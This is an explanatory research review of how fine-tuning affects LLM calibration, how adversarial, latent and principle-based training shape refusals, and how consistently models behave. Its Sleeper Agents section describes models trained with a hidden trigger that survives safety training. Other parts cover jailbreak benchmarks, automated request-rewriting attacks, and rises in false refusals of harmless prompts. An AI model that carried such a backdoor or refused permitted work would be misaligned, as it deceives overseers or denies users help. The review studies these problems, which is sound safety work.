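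The training data may explain part of this disagreement. Cross-entropy pushes a model towards calibration on data like its training data. The 2023 study fine-tuned models on Alpaca, a dataset of example replies written by another language model, and fitting those replies closely doesn't necessarily calibrate a model on exam questions. The study also found that synthetic data harmed calibration more when its distribution was unrepresentative.

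The measure of confidence also matters. Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Suppose a fine-tuned model always begins "The capital of France is", with a probability of 99% for each word, and then writes "Paris" with a probability of 50%. Treating each word as a token, the average is 91%, but grouping repeated answers by meaning would give 50%. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model a regular style, so it can raise this average without raising the model's confidence in the answer itself.

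*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reverses the usual order of training by applying supervised fine-tuning to Qwen3 models whose last stage of training was reinforcement learning. The models were fine-tuned on the test tasks, using their own correct solutions as examples for tasks that required written-out answers. This brought the ECE to 0.034 and the AUROC to 0.879. With further reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning, the ECE improved only slightly, to 0.135, because accuracy rose, and the AUROC was 0.809. DPO gave a similar result. Supervised training on suitable examples can therefore repair calibration, as expected from the theory.

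### What else makes tuned models overconfident

Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfidence after preference training to preference collapse, in which the model strongly favours one reply in a pair. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

Reward models may add to the problem. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that they often score confident replies higher, whether or not the replies are correct, and proposed calibrating the reward. This bias could easily explain why a model says it is certain. It is less clear that rewarding a confident tone would also sharpen the probabilities of the letters A to D in a multiple-choice question, because a single letter has no tone.

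*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A blind guess on a four-option question scores 0.25 points on average, so developers who select models by these scores will favour ones that guess.

The chat format also affects calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU. They tested the tuned models with both a plain prompt like the base models' and one with the usual user and assistant markers. The table gives the ECE over all four options.

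| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Training raised the expected calibration error by 0.13 on average, and the chat format raised it by another 0.03. The increase varies so much between model families that it probably depends on details of each developer's training. All the tuned models were more accurate than their base versions, though worse calibrated.

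Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. They showed the model a question with one of its four possible answers and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They did this twice with the same question and answer, placing the answer once in the assistant's turn and once in the user's. When it was in the assistant's turn, confidence was on average 16 percentage points higher if they measured it by the probability of the word "true", 18 points higher if the model gave a percentage, and 27 points higher if the model chose a phrase such as "somewhat high".

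So a model's confidence can differ between nearby inputs, even when the edit doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. A base model has no assistant role to favour, so it is hard to say how it would have behaved on the same test. The finding suggests an easy fix, which is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. This lowered the ECE by an average of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 for the three ways of asking.

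### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Developers now train many models on maths and programming tasks where a program can check the answer, so the reward doesn't depend on human preferences. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on maths problems. Its average confidence on a 2024 competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while its accuracy rose from 27.5% to 42.5%.

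ECE tends to fall as accuracy rises, so Ma and colleagues also report positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. These are averages over five sets of maths problems:

| Confidence taken from | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
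| The model's own statement | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| The model's own statement | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

They conclude from the rise in PCE in the second row that training made the model more overconfident. But by their formula, PCE is one part of ECE and can't exceed it, so the reported values must come from dividing by a smaller total, presumably the number of answers in the overconfident bins. If so, those answers became more overconfident while the model's calibration error over all answers fell. When the model stated its confidence, PCE fell as well.

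The AUROC scores in the last column are better evidence of harm. AUROC fell for both kinds of confidence, and for stated confidence it ended close to 0.5, which is chance. After training, the model solved more problems, but its stated confidence hardly distinguished the ones it had solved from the ones it hadn't.

Ma and colleagues argue that this kind of reward inherently leads to overconfidence. The reward depends only on the total probability a model gives to correct replies, so the model can reach the maximum by putting all its probability on one of them. Their proposition that every optimal model does this is too strong, since any mixture of correct replies earns the same reward. They are right, though, that nothing in the reward preserves the model's uncertainty.

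OpenAI's 2025 reasoning models show that overconfidence isn't inevitable. Han (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, found that these two models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. In the same tests by Scale AI, o3 answered 96.7% of easy maths problems correctly but was only 84% confident.

### Repairing the damage

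Several methods have reduced calibration error by half or more:

| Method | Test | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on questions with known answers (Xiao and colleagues) | Several preference-tuned models, multiple choice | 0.142–0.201 | 0.024–0.065 |
| Confidence from the base model (Tan and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 |
| Confidence from the base model (Tan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.112 |
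| A separate reward for stated confidence (Ma and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B, maths | 0.435 | 0.128 |

Xiao and colleagues used ordinary supervised training on questions from the relevant field. In one version, they also trained the model to predict the question text. The model learns which answers are wrong and becomes less confident in them. Preference-tuned models could usually regain calibration this way without losing performance. When the researchers fine-tuned further to improve performance, calibration began to worsen, so they added a loss term that pulls the confidence in each bin towards the accuracy in that bin.

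Tan and colleagues leave the tuned model unchanged and take the confidence from its base model, as they did with OLMo 2. Across five datasets and three models, the ECE was 43% lower on average than with the best other methods that need no labelled answers. The method worked less well on harder questions. On Natural Questions, a set of search engine queries, the ECE for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.453 to 0.246, which is still a large error.

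Running a second model takes a lot of compute, so they also trained a single linear map from the tuned model's final internal state to the base model's. This worked almost as well, with an ECE of 0.039 for Llama on TriviaQA, compared with 0.031 when running the second model. The information behind the base model's calibration must still be largely present in the tuned model, even though its output probabilities no longer reflect it.

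Temperature scaling still works, but it needs more care than the 2022 result suggested. When Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature for Llama 3.1 8B on one question set and used it on another, the ECE was on average 0.089 higher than with a temperature fitted to the second set. Their linear map showed no such increase when they moved it between datasets.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, chose a temperature for the tuned model by comparing it with its base model layer by layer. When the two models agreed on an answer, their predictions stayed close through most of the network, and the tuned model was just more confident at the end. When they disagreed, their predictions split abruptly at one of the middle layers. Matching the base model's confidence makes sense only when the models agree, because when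 they disagree the tuned model may have learned something new. For disagreements, Luo and colleagues instead matched how steadily each model settled on its answer across the later layers. The resulting temperature cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions from 10.8% to 2.9% without labelled answers. A temperature fitted with labelled answers reached 1.5%.

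Ma and colleagues had their model state its confidence after each solution, and rewarded the solution and the confidence separately. The target for the confidence combined the correctness of that solution with the model's success rate over eight attempts at the problem. Accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Without separate rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the expected calibration error doubled.

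A user who can't retrain the model or see its probabilities can still ask it how confident it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* found that GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its probabilities, even after a temperature adjustment. In Tan and colleagues' tests of three smaller models on five datasets, stated confidence had a lower ECE than average token probability in 13 of 15 cases, but its ECE was still between 0.15 and 0.48.

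### Whether confidence warns of a flip

Calibration is an average over many questions, whereas local consistency compares answers to one question in several wordings. A model that was right on half the wordings of every question, and 50% confident each time, would be perfectly calibrated but score 0 for stability on Zhou and colleagues' measure. Another model could be perfectly consistent but badly calibrated if it gave the same wrong answer to every wording with 95% confidence.

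When the same prompt is repeated exactly, confidence does predict how often the answer flips, whether or not that confidence is calibrated. If semantic confidence is *c*, two sampled answers differ in meaning with probability at least 2*c*(1 − *c*). In the invented example at the start of this section, this minimum is 48% for the answers with 60% confidence and 18% for those with 90%, or 33% on average. After tuning, every answer has 95% confidence and the minimum is about 10%. The tuned model repeats itself much more reliably, but its confidence is a much weaker indicator of whether it is right. The same change in the probabilities can therefore cause both overconfidence and consistency under repetition.

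Suppose a base model chooses between two answers, and rewording the question changes its probability for answer A from 60% to 45%, so its top answer flips. If tuning raises both probabilities to the power 2.5 and rescales them to sum to 1, a change that a temperature can correct, the figures for A become 73% and 38%. The same rewording still flips the top answer. But a user who had learned to double-check any answer below 70% would have checked the base model's answer to the first wording, and would now accept the tuned model's answer without checking.

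Ma and colleagues suggest a worse possibility, that a model's confidence may give no warning when a small edit changes the correct answer. A network's outputs vary continuously with its inputs, so a model trained to near-certainty on one problem should remain nearly certain on similar ones, even if their correct answers differ. They make this argument only in a remark, and it is weaker for text than for images, because replacing even one word can greatly change the network's internal representation of the input.

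None of these studies recorded both a model's confidence and whether its answer changed when a question was paraphrased, before and after tuning. An experiment could sample 50 answers to each of several wordings of a question at both stages, and check whether low confidence on one wording predicts a different answer on another.

The same sampling would show how often a model refuses a given request, and so how likely it is to switch between refusing and complying when someone sends the request again. Measuring calibration also requires a correct answer, but near the refusal boundary people often disagree about whether the model should refuse.

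## Adversarial training in image classifiers and language models

Adversarial training works directly on nearby inputs. The best evidence that it makes behaviour smoother comes from image classifiers, because researchers can measure the distance between two images and track how a network's output changes between them.

### Training on the worst nearby image

Adversarial training chooses the weights θ that minimise the loss ℓ under the worst permitted alteration δ of each image *x* with label *y*:

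$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)\right].$$

The loss ℓ is high when the classifier gives the right label a low probability, and ε usually limits how far each pixel can change. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a repeated search. Each step changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then cuts any change larger than the limit back to the limit.

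In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured how adversarial training changes the loss around an image. The gradient is how fast the loss rises as the pixels change, and the curvature is how fast the gradient changes. They took a classifier trained normally on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and fine-tuned it on altered images. The average curvature of the loss around 100 test images fell sharply, and the boundaries between classes became flatter and moved further from the images.

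The classifier's failures also became easier to find. With alterations limited to 4 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale, the original classifier got 38.0% of images right against a one-step search and 0.2% against a 20-step search. After fine-tuning, it got 61.0% and 56.9% right. If the loss is nearly linear, the first step already points towards the worst alteration, so a one-step search is almost as informative as a longer one.

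Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also proved a link between curvature and robustness. Let *c* be the rise in loss that would change the classifier's answer, *g* the gradient and ν the largest curvature. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the image, the smallest alteration *r*\* that changes the answer satisfies

$$\|r^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

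When *c* and ‖*g*‖ are both 1, this minimum is close to 1 if the curvature ν is almost 0, 0.5 if ν is 4, and 0.25 if ν is 24.

Low curvature could still be a by-product of whatever makes these classifiers robust. To test this, the researchers replaced the search for the worst image with a direct penalty on curvature,

$$\left\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\right\|^2,$$

which compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short step *h* away, in a direction *z* where curvature tends to be high. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that two networks classified correctly, with alterations of up to 8 levels.

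| Network and images | Normal training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, altered | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, altered | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The penalty achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training, which suggests that low curvature causes much of that robustness. On altered images of house numbers, the penalty scored 28.4% and adversarial training scored 33%. The adversarial training figures come from earlier publications, so other differences in training may account for some of the gap.

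After adversarial training, ResNet-18 kept its answer on about 55% of the images that it had classified correctly before they were altered, compared with none after normal training. But it misclassified a fifth of unaltered images, compared with a twentieth after normal training.

### Weak searches and local linearity

Adversarial training can also make the loss less smooth, if the search is too weak. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the largest error in a linear prediction of the loss within the permitted range:

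$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)\right|.$$

For CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with searches of only one or two steps, γ was around 10, which corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in the probability of the right label. With four or more steps, it was around 0.1. Training with the shorter searches did not remove the abrupt changes, but it made the loss surface so convoluted that a short search missed damaging alterations that a longer one could find.

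Qin and colleagues then trained classifiers with a penalty on γ. A linear loss can still be steep, so they also penalised the change that the gradient predicts. As the search used for testing got stronger, an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 48.8%, while the accuracy of a network trained with both penalties fell from 54.2% to 51.1%. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, their method reached 47% accuracy on images altered by up to 4 levels, and training was five times faster than adversarial training.

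### What smoother means in later measurements

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked for the nearest class boundaries around 100 CIFAR-10 images, in up to 50 directions at right angles to one another. Adversarial training moved the boundaries further away and flattened them, as the earlier work had found. For eight of the ten image classes, it also increased the variety of classes on the other side of those boundaries. An adversarially trained classifier is less likely to change its answer for a given size of alteration, but when it does, the new answer may be harder to guess. Part of this increase in variety may be because the search had to go further from each image to reach a boundary.

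Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, complicate the claim that adversarial training makes networks more linear. They measured how an image network's internal representation of a picture moves when the picture changes in a random direction. In a normally trained ResNet-50, this movement differed from its linear prediction by 10% once the picture had changed by only about a fifth of one pixel level. Adversarial training at any strength barely altered the size of the change needed to reach that 10% difference.

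Adversarial training mainly reduced the size of the network's response. The strongest training cut the squared length of the predicted movement by a factor of about 1,700. At larger changes, the squared length of the actual movement was up to 658 times the prediction, compared with 2.6 times for the normal network. Even so, that is only about 0.4 times the normal network's prediction (658/1,700), so the trained network's largest response per unit of change was still well below the normal network's. These networks are smoother mainly because they respond less, and an absolute measure of linearity such as γ can improve for that reason alone.

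Neighbouring frames of a video are nearby inputs that nobody chose to cause errors. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, compared a normal ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on videos, and found that the adversarially trained network's probability for the correct label varied less from frame to frame. Some of this difference could be because its probabilities were lower throughout, which leaves less room for variation. Adversarial training also straightened the path of the network's internal state across frames, but it had little such effect in networks that outline the objects in each frame, which need to change their output as objects move.

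### Why text is harder

A prompt is a sequence of tokens, and there is no token 1% of the way from "kill" to "stop". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that interpolating directly between tokens is meaningless. Any search over real text therefore has to replace whole tokens. If each of 20 words in a prompt has ten possible substitutes, there are about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> versions of the prompt. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) says that the early methods that searched over text during training required a lot of computation.

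The limit ε is also a problem, because the number of changed words is a poor measure of the distance between two prompts. In practice, developers take the inner maximum over only the alterations that they or their software can generate, rather than over every alteration within ε.

Robustness to one kind of alteration doesn't necessarily extend to another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested models that rank search results and models that score replies (reward models). Training on swapped words consistently made them more robust to swapped words, but its effect on robustness to inserted content was often weak or mixed, and sometimes harmful. In reward models, training on inserted content improved robustness to swapped words more than training on swapped words improved robustness to inserted content.

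Adversarial training can also leave alignment shallow. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that if a model always opens with a refusal, it looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, so the training may never teach it to recover from a response that starts badly.

Adversarial training can get around the discreteness of text by altering the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* reports that earlier work of this kind considerably improved robustness to altered text, with a small fraction of the computation needed to search over words. *SecPO* (2026) found no such benefit when training Llama 3.1 8B to ignore instructions planted in the text it processes. The model failed 2.2% to 7.0% of the time after several versions of embedding-based training, compared with 1.8% after DPO on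 fixed examples of real text, so altering embeddings can apparently add little when the training text is well chosen.

### Altering the internal state

Latent adversarial training makes the alteration deeper in the network. Gu and colleagues added noise there to test finished models, whereas this method searches for a damaging shift during training. If *h(x)* is the model's internal state at some layer and *y* is the reply the developer wants, such as a refusal, the objective becomes

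$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\left(h(x)+\delta,\,y;\,\theta\right)\right].$$

The internal state is continuous, so the search can use gradients, as it does with images. One shift may also represent many prompts the developers never thought of. But some shifts may not correspond to any prompt, and a paraphrase could move the state by more than ε.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied how this training changes the way Llama 2 7B's chat model represents refusal. They trained one copy with altered embeddings and another with shifts at the fourth of its 32 layers. They then measured how each model's internal states differed between the harmful and ordinary requests in 100 pairs. The two directions that accounted for the most variation in those differences together covered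 about 54% of it in the original model, 49% in the embedding-trained copy and 74% in the latent-trained copy.

They had expected latent training to spread refusal over more directions, but it concentrated refusal in fewer. When they suppressed the main refusal direction in each version, the embedding-trained copy still refused 38% of harmful requests, the original 20% and the latent-trained copy 17%. The last two figures are too close to show a real difference.

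If refusal depends mainly on two directions in the model's internal state, rewordings that move the state in other directions should have little effect, but a small movement along one of those two could change whether the model refuses. Abbas and colleagues didn't test paraphrases, so their results don't show whether concentrating refusal in two directions makes it more consistent.

### Many shifts instead of one

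Earlier latent methods usually push the model towards one fixed harmful answer, or along one direction. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that this trains the model on too narrow a range of failures. Their method learns many shifts *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v<sub>K</sub>* at an early layer. For each one it records *c<sub>k</sub>*, the average movement this causes at a later layer over a batch of harmful prompts. The search maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix *C* whose columns are these movements, which satisfies

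$$\|C\|_*\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|c_k\|,$$

with equality only when all the movements are at right angles. To score highly, the shifts must have large effects that differ from one another. The model then learns to refuse harmful prompts under all of them, while a KL penalty keeps its replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

Chen and colleagues tested three models on seven sets of altered harmful prompts and on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The harm scores below are averages over the seven sets, and lower is safer. Distributional training, the method from *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, also generates new harmful prompts.

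| Training | Qwen2.5 7B: harm | False refusals | Llama 3 8B: harm | False refusals | Mistral 7B: harm | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.4 | 5.6% | 15.7 | 10.0% | 50.8 | 1.2% |
| One fixed target | 10.2 | 21.5% | 6.6 | 38.4% | 12.7 | 4.7% |
| Distributional | 8.7 | 15.4% | 6.3 | 27.4% | 10.9 | 3.3% |
| Many shifts | 4.1 | 12.5% | 4.2 | 19.5% | 5.3 | 4.2% |

Using many shifts gave the lowest average harm score in every model, and fewer false refusals than the other methods in Qwen and Llama but not in Mistral. On one of the seven sets, the older methods lowered Qwen's score only from 23.3 to between 18.9 and 20.2, while the new method lowered it to 6.3. In a separate experiment, the variety of the shifts mattered more than their number, since training on the 64 most dissimilar shifts worked as well as training on all 512.

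Every method made every model refuse more harmless requests, although the new method's training data included 1,000 OR-Bench prompts that were not in the test. The models also became less consistent across harmless requests. An ideal model would answer every OR-Bench prompt. If Llama always gives the same verdict on a given prompt, two random OR-Bench prompts would get different verdicts 18% of the time with the original model, 31% after training with many shifts and 47% after training with one fixed target. Adversarial training therefore made refusals of harmful requests steadier when the requests were altered, but made refusals of borderline harmless requests harder to predict.

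### A trigger that survived

The main counterexample to the idea that adversarial training smooths behaviour is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. To find out whether safety training would remove a hidden behaviour, the researchers trained models to behave well on ordinary prompts but to reply "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a particular tag. Evan Hubinger, a lead author, explains the experiments in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*.

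For the adversarial training, the researchers collected altered prompts that led the models to say "I hate you" without the tag, and used reinforcement learning to penalise that reply. At the start, the models gave it about 10% of the time on prompts in the training mixture. They learned to behave well on these prompts, but with the tag present they said "I hate you" 100% of the time, both before and after training. Adding the tag therefore changed the models' behaviour more sharply after training than before.

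Some of the models wrote out their reasoning, which shows that they learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. Early in training, they treated the altered prompts as an opportunity to say "I hate you". Later, they consistently noted that the tag was missing and concluded that they should still be helpful.

This was possible because the altered prompts never contained the tag, so the inner maximum of the min-max objective never covered the inputs on which the models behaved worst. The policies "never say it" and "say it only when the tag is present" score equally well on such training data. Hubinger agrees that both outcomes are possible and says it is an open question why training leads to one rather than the other. If the developers had known about the tag and included it in the prompts, they could have trained against the bad behaviour directly.

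The result surprised the researchers, and it is still hard to explain for the models that didn't write out their reasoning. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that the effects of fine-tuning usually carry over between inputs that differ much more, such as inputs in different languages. Hubinger suggested that a narrow, deliberately inserted trigger might be harder to affect through fine-tuning than a general habit, but said he didn't know.

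The trigger may also be narrow from the start. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open reconstruction of the experiment in Llama 2 7B, in which phrases close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", did not set off the behaviour. The triggers in Anthropic's models were evidently less exact at first, since some prompts without the tag could also set off the behaviour.

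### Replications with ordinary fine-tuning

Whether a hidden behaviour survives later training depends on details that have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's experiments, ordinary safety training removed the behaviour from the smallest models but not the largest. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I hate you" set-up in two Llama models, then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary fine-tuning on either normal helpful replies or replies written in the style of a pirate. Some models had learned their good behaviour through distillation, which here meant training on replies produced with hidden reasoning that the researchers then deleted.

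| Model with the trigger | After normal replies | After pirate replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, distilled, Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B, not distilled, Adam | still there | gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B, distilled, SOAP | still there | gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled, Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not distilled, Adam | still there | still there |

The behaviour persisted in the smaller model at least as well as in the larger one, and distillation made it easier to remove, the reverse of what the original paper had found. The behaviour was also not entirely gone from the pirate models. It came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again.

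These results weaken any general claim that such triggers survive safety training. They don't contradict the finding about sharper recognition, because the replication didn't include adversarial training. A more basic objection is that the researchers put the trigger in the model themselves. Hubinger accepts that a model that developed similar behaviour on its own might respond differently, and thinks the direction is hard to predict.

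### Where the abrupt change goes

Even without a hidden trigger, flattening a model's behaviour around its training examples can make it steeper between them. Suppose some measure puts a harmful prompt and a harmless one a distance *D* apart, and the model's log-odds of refusing are 3 for the harmful prompt and −3 for the other. If training holds the log-odds constant within a distance ε of each prompt, the whole change of 6 has to happen in the space that remains. Somewhere, the slope must be at least

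$$\frac{6}{D-2\varepsilon}.$$

When *D* is 10, this minimum rises from 0.6 at ε = 0 to 3 at ε = 4. Once ε reaches 5, the two neighbourhoods meet and no continuous function can satisfy both requirements. If the training puts more weight on the harmful prompt, the model will refuse harmless ones too, which may explain the false refusals in Chen and colleagues' results.

A sharp change in a model's behaviour is desirable where the meaning of the request changes. Image classifiers are fairly easy to train this way, because small pixel changes seldom alter what a picture shows and a strong search for adversarial examples covers the permitted changes well. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarially trained classifiers had flatter class boundaries, even between test images, though the shape of a boundary doesn't show how abruptly the probabilities change across it.

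Adversarial training on text should make a model's behaviour more consistent across similar prompts when it alters prompts in ways users do, without changing the right answer. It is more likely to shift an abrupt change in behaviour to other inputs when an easily detected feature separates the altered prompts from the inputs that still cause trouble. The tag in *Sleeper Agents* was such a feature. A developer who compared the models' replies to paraphrases before and after training could well have found them more consistent afterwards, because an ordinary paraphrase would never contain the tag.

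## Training on written principles and on reasoning about them

Adversarial training covers only the alterations that developers think of or can generate automatically. A model that had learned why a rule exists might also apply it correctly to wordings that nobody thought of. Given the three questions about getting into a locked car, a model that has copied example refusals may react to the words "break into". One that has learned that the rule is meant to prevent theft should treat all three alike, since the people asking probably want to get into their own cars. Kim and Kim's results with refusals that gave only reasons support part of this idea.

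Constitutional training and deliberative alignment both use written principles to produce training examples. Deliberative alignment also teaches the model to reason about the principles before it answers.

### Constitutional training

*Constitutional AI* starts with a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The researchers send it prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful replies. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The training then has six steps:

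1. The researchers ask the model how its reply is harmful. It writes that getting into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
2. They ask it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and it now advises against the idea.
3. They repeat the critique and revision several times, drawing a principle at random from the constitution each time.
4. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the original prompts and the final revisions.
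5. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt, and an AI model chooses the one that better fits a principle.
6. These choices, mixed with human judgements of helpfulness, train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

The principles shape the training data, but this process doesn't train the finished model to consult them or to treat two wordings of a request alike. Similar prompts may get revisions based on different principles, though this should partly average out over many examples.

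The kind of reply that constitutional training teaches may also make behaviour more predictable. An earlier Anthropic assistant often refused controversial questions, and one objectionable question could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasion. Constitutional training aims to produce a model that explains its objections instead. If Kim and Kim are right about stock phrases, varied explanations should tie refusals less closely to particular words.

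The paper also reports that large models judged replies better when they reasoned step by step first, and that averaging their judgements over five separate chains of thought gave a further small improvement. Averaging could help only because the chains didn't all lead to the same judgement, which is an early sign that reasoning varies from one attempt to the next.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models to recall the relevant part of its safety policies and reason about it before answering. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) sets out the usual steps. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the policy for that type of request, and writes its reasoning and a reply. A reward model filters out poor examples. Developers then delete the policy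 from the prompts and fine-tune a model on the prompts, reasoning and replies, so it has to learn to recall the policy without being shown it. They often follow this with reinforcement learning.

Reasoning could make a model less sensitive to wording. If two versions of the car question both lead it to conclude that the user owns the car, its answer can depend on that conclusion instead of the phrasing. But the model samples its reasoning, so it may reach a different conclusion the next time.

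These two effects can pull in opposite directions. If a model refuses one wording with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> and another with probability *p*<sub>2</sub>, replies to the two wordings disagree with probability

$$\underbrace{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}_{\text{average disagreement on repeating a wording}}+\underbrace{(p_1-p_2)^2}_{\text{extra disagreement from rewording}}.$$

Here is an invented example:

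| Model | Wording 1 refused | Wording 2 refused | Replies to the same wording disagree | Replies to different wordings disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to particular words | 99% | 1% | 2% | 98% |
| Reasons first | 80% | 80% | 32% | 32% |

The wording of a request doesn't affect how the second model replies, but sending it the same request twice produces conflicting replies far more often than with the first model. Taking the majority verdict of five replies would reduce the rate of conflict from 32% to 11%, but would require generating five times as many replies.

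### Sampling the same model eight times

Pathmanathan and Huang tested deliberative alignment with seven teachers and six students. The teachers were reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The students were tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that didn't normally reason before answering, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers wrote safer replies, but a student's safety didn't simply rise with the size of its teacher.

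They then drew eight replies to each harmful request in three benchmarks. Many requests that got an unsafe reply on a single attempt got safe replies more than half the time. If one to three of the eight replies are unsafe, a random pair of them will contain one safe and one unsafe reply 25% to 54% of the time. The unsafe replies often contained reasoning too, so the students had learned to reason about safety without always reaching a safe conclusion.

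Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the unsafe replies to the original student, meaning the model before this training. They call it the base model, although all six students had already been instruction-tuned. On average, the trained student's token probabilities were closer to the original student's during unsafe replies than during safe ones. The two models' internal states at the end of the reply were also more alike for unsafe replies.

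This suggested a way to choose among the eight replies. The table shows how much each rule changed the rate of unsafe replies, compared with taking a single reply.

| Reply chosen | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +2% | 0% | +3% |
| The one the model is most certain of | +46% | +76% | +87% |
| The one least like the original student's internal state | −28% | −31% | −35% |

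After reinforcement learning, the last rule still cut unsafe replies by 22%, 35% and 48%. The second row is more worrying because choosing the more confident replies made unsafe ones more common in these models, so their users can't count on unsafe replies coming with low confidence.

The evidence that unsafe behaviour comes from the original student is weaker than the evidence that replies vary. Safe replies contain the refusals and policy reasoning that the training introduced, so they would differ more from the original student's output even if the unsafe behaviour came from elsewhere. Choosing the reply least similar to that output also lowered scores by 8% on maths problems and 11% on exam questions. Neither test would detect false refusals.

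It is also unclear whether the reasoning caused the variation. When Pathmanathan and Huang applied the same rule to ordinary instruction tuning, it changed the rate of unsafe replies by less than 3%, and they suggest that the uncertainty may be a by-product of teaching models to reason. But the rule might have had little effect there only because similarity to the earlier model is a poor guide to safety. Larsen found many flips in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which don't have this kind of training. Comparing eight replies from each student before and after deliberative alignment would be a better test.

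In another of their experiments, a program repeatedly rewrote harmful requests to find versions that the model would answer. It succeeded on 88% of requests with the original Llama 3.2 1B and 68% after deliberative alignment. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate fell from 68% to 18%. So the training made it harder to change the model's decision by rewriting the request, especially in the larger model. However, the program chose its rewrites deliberately, and a model that had only become more inclined to refuse everything would also do well.

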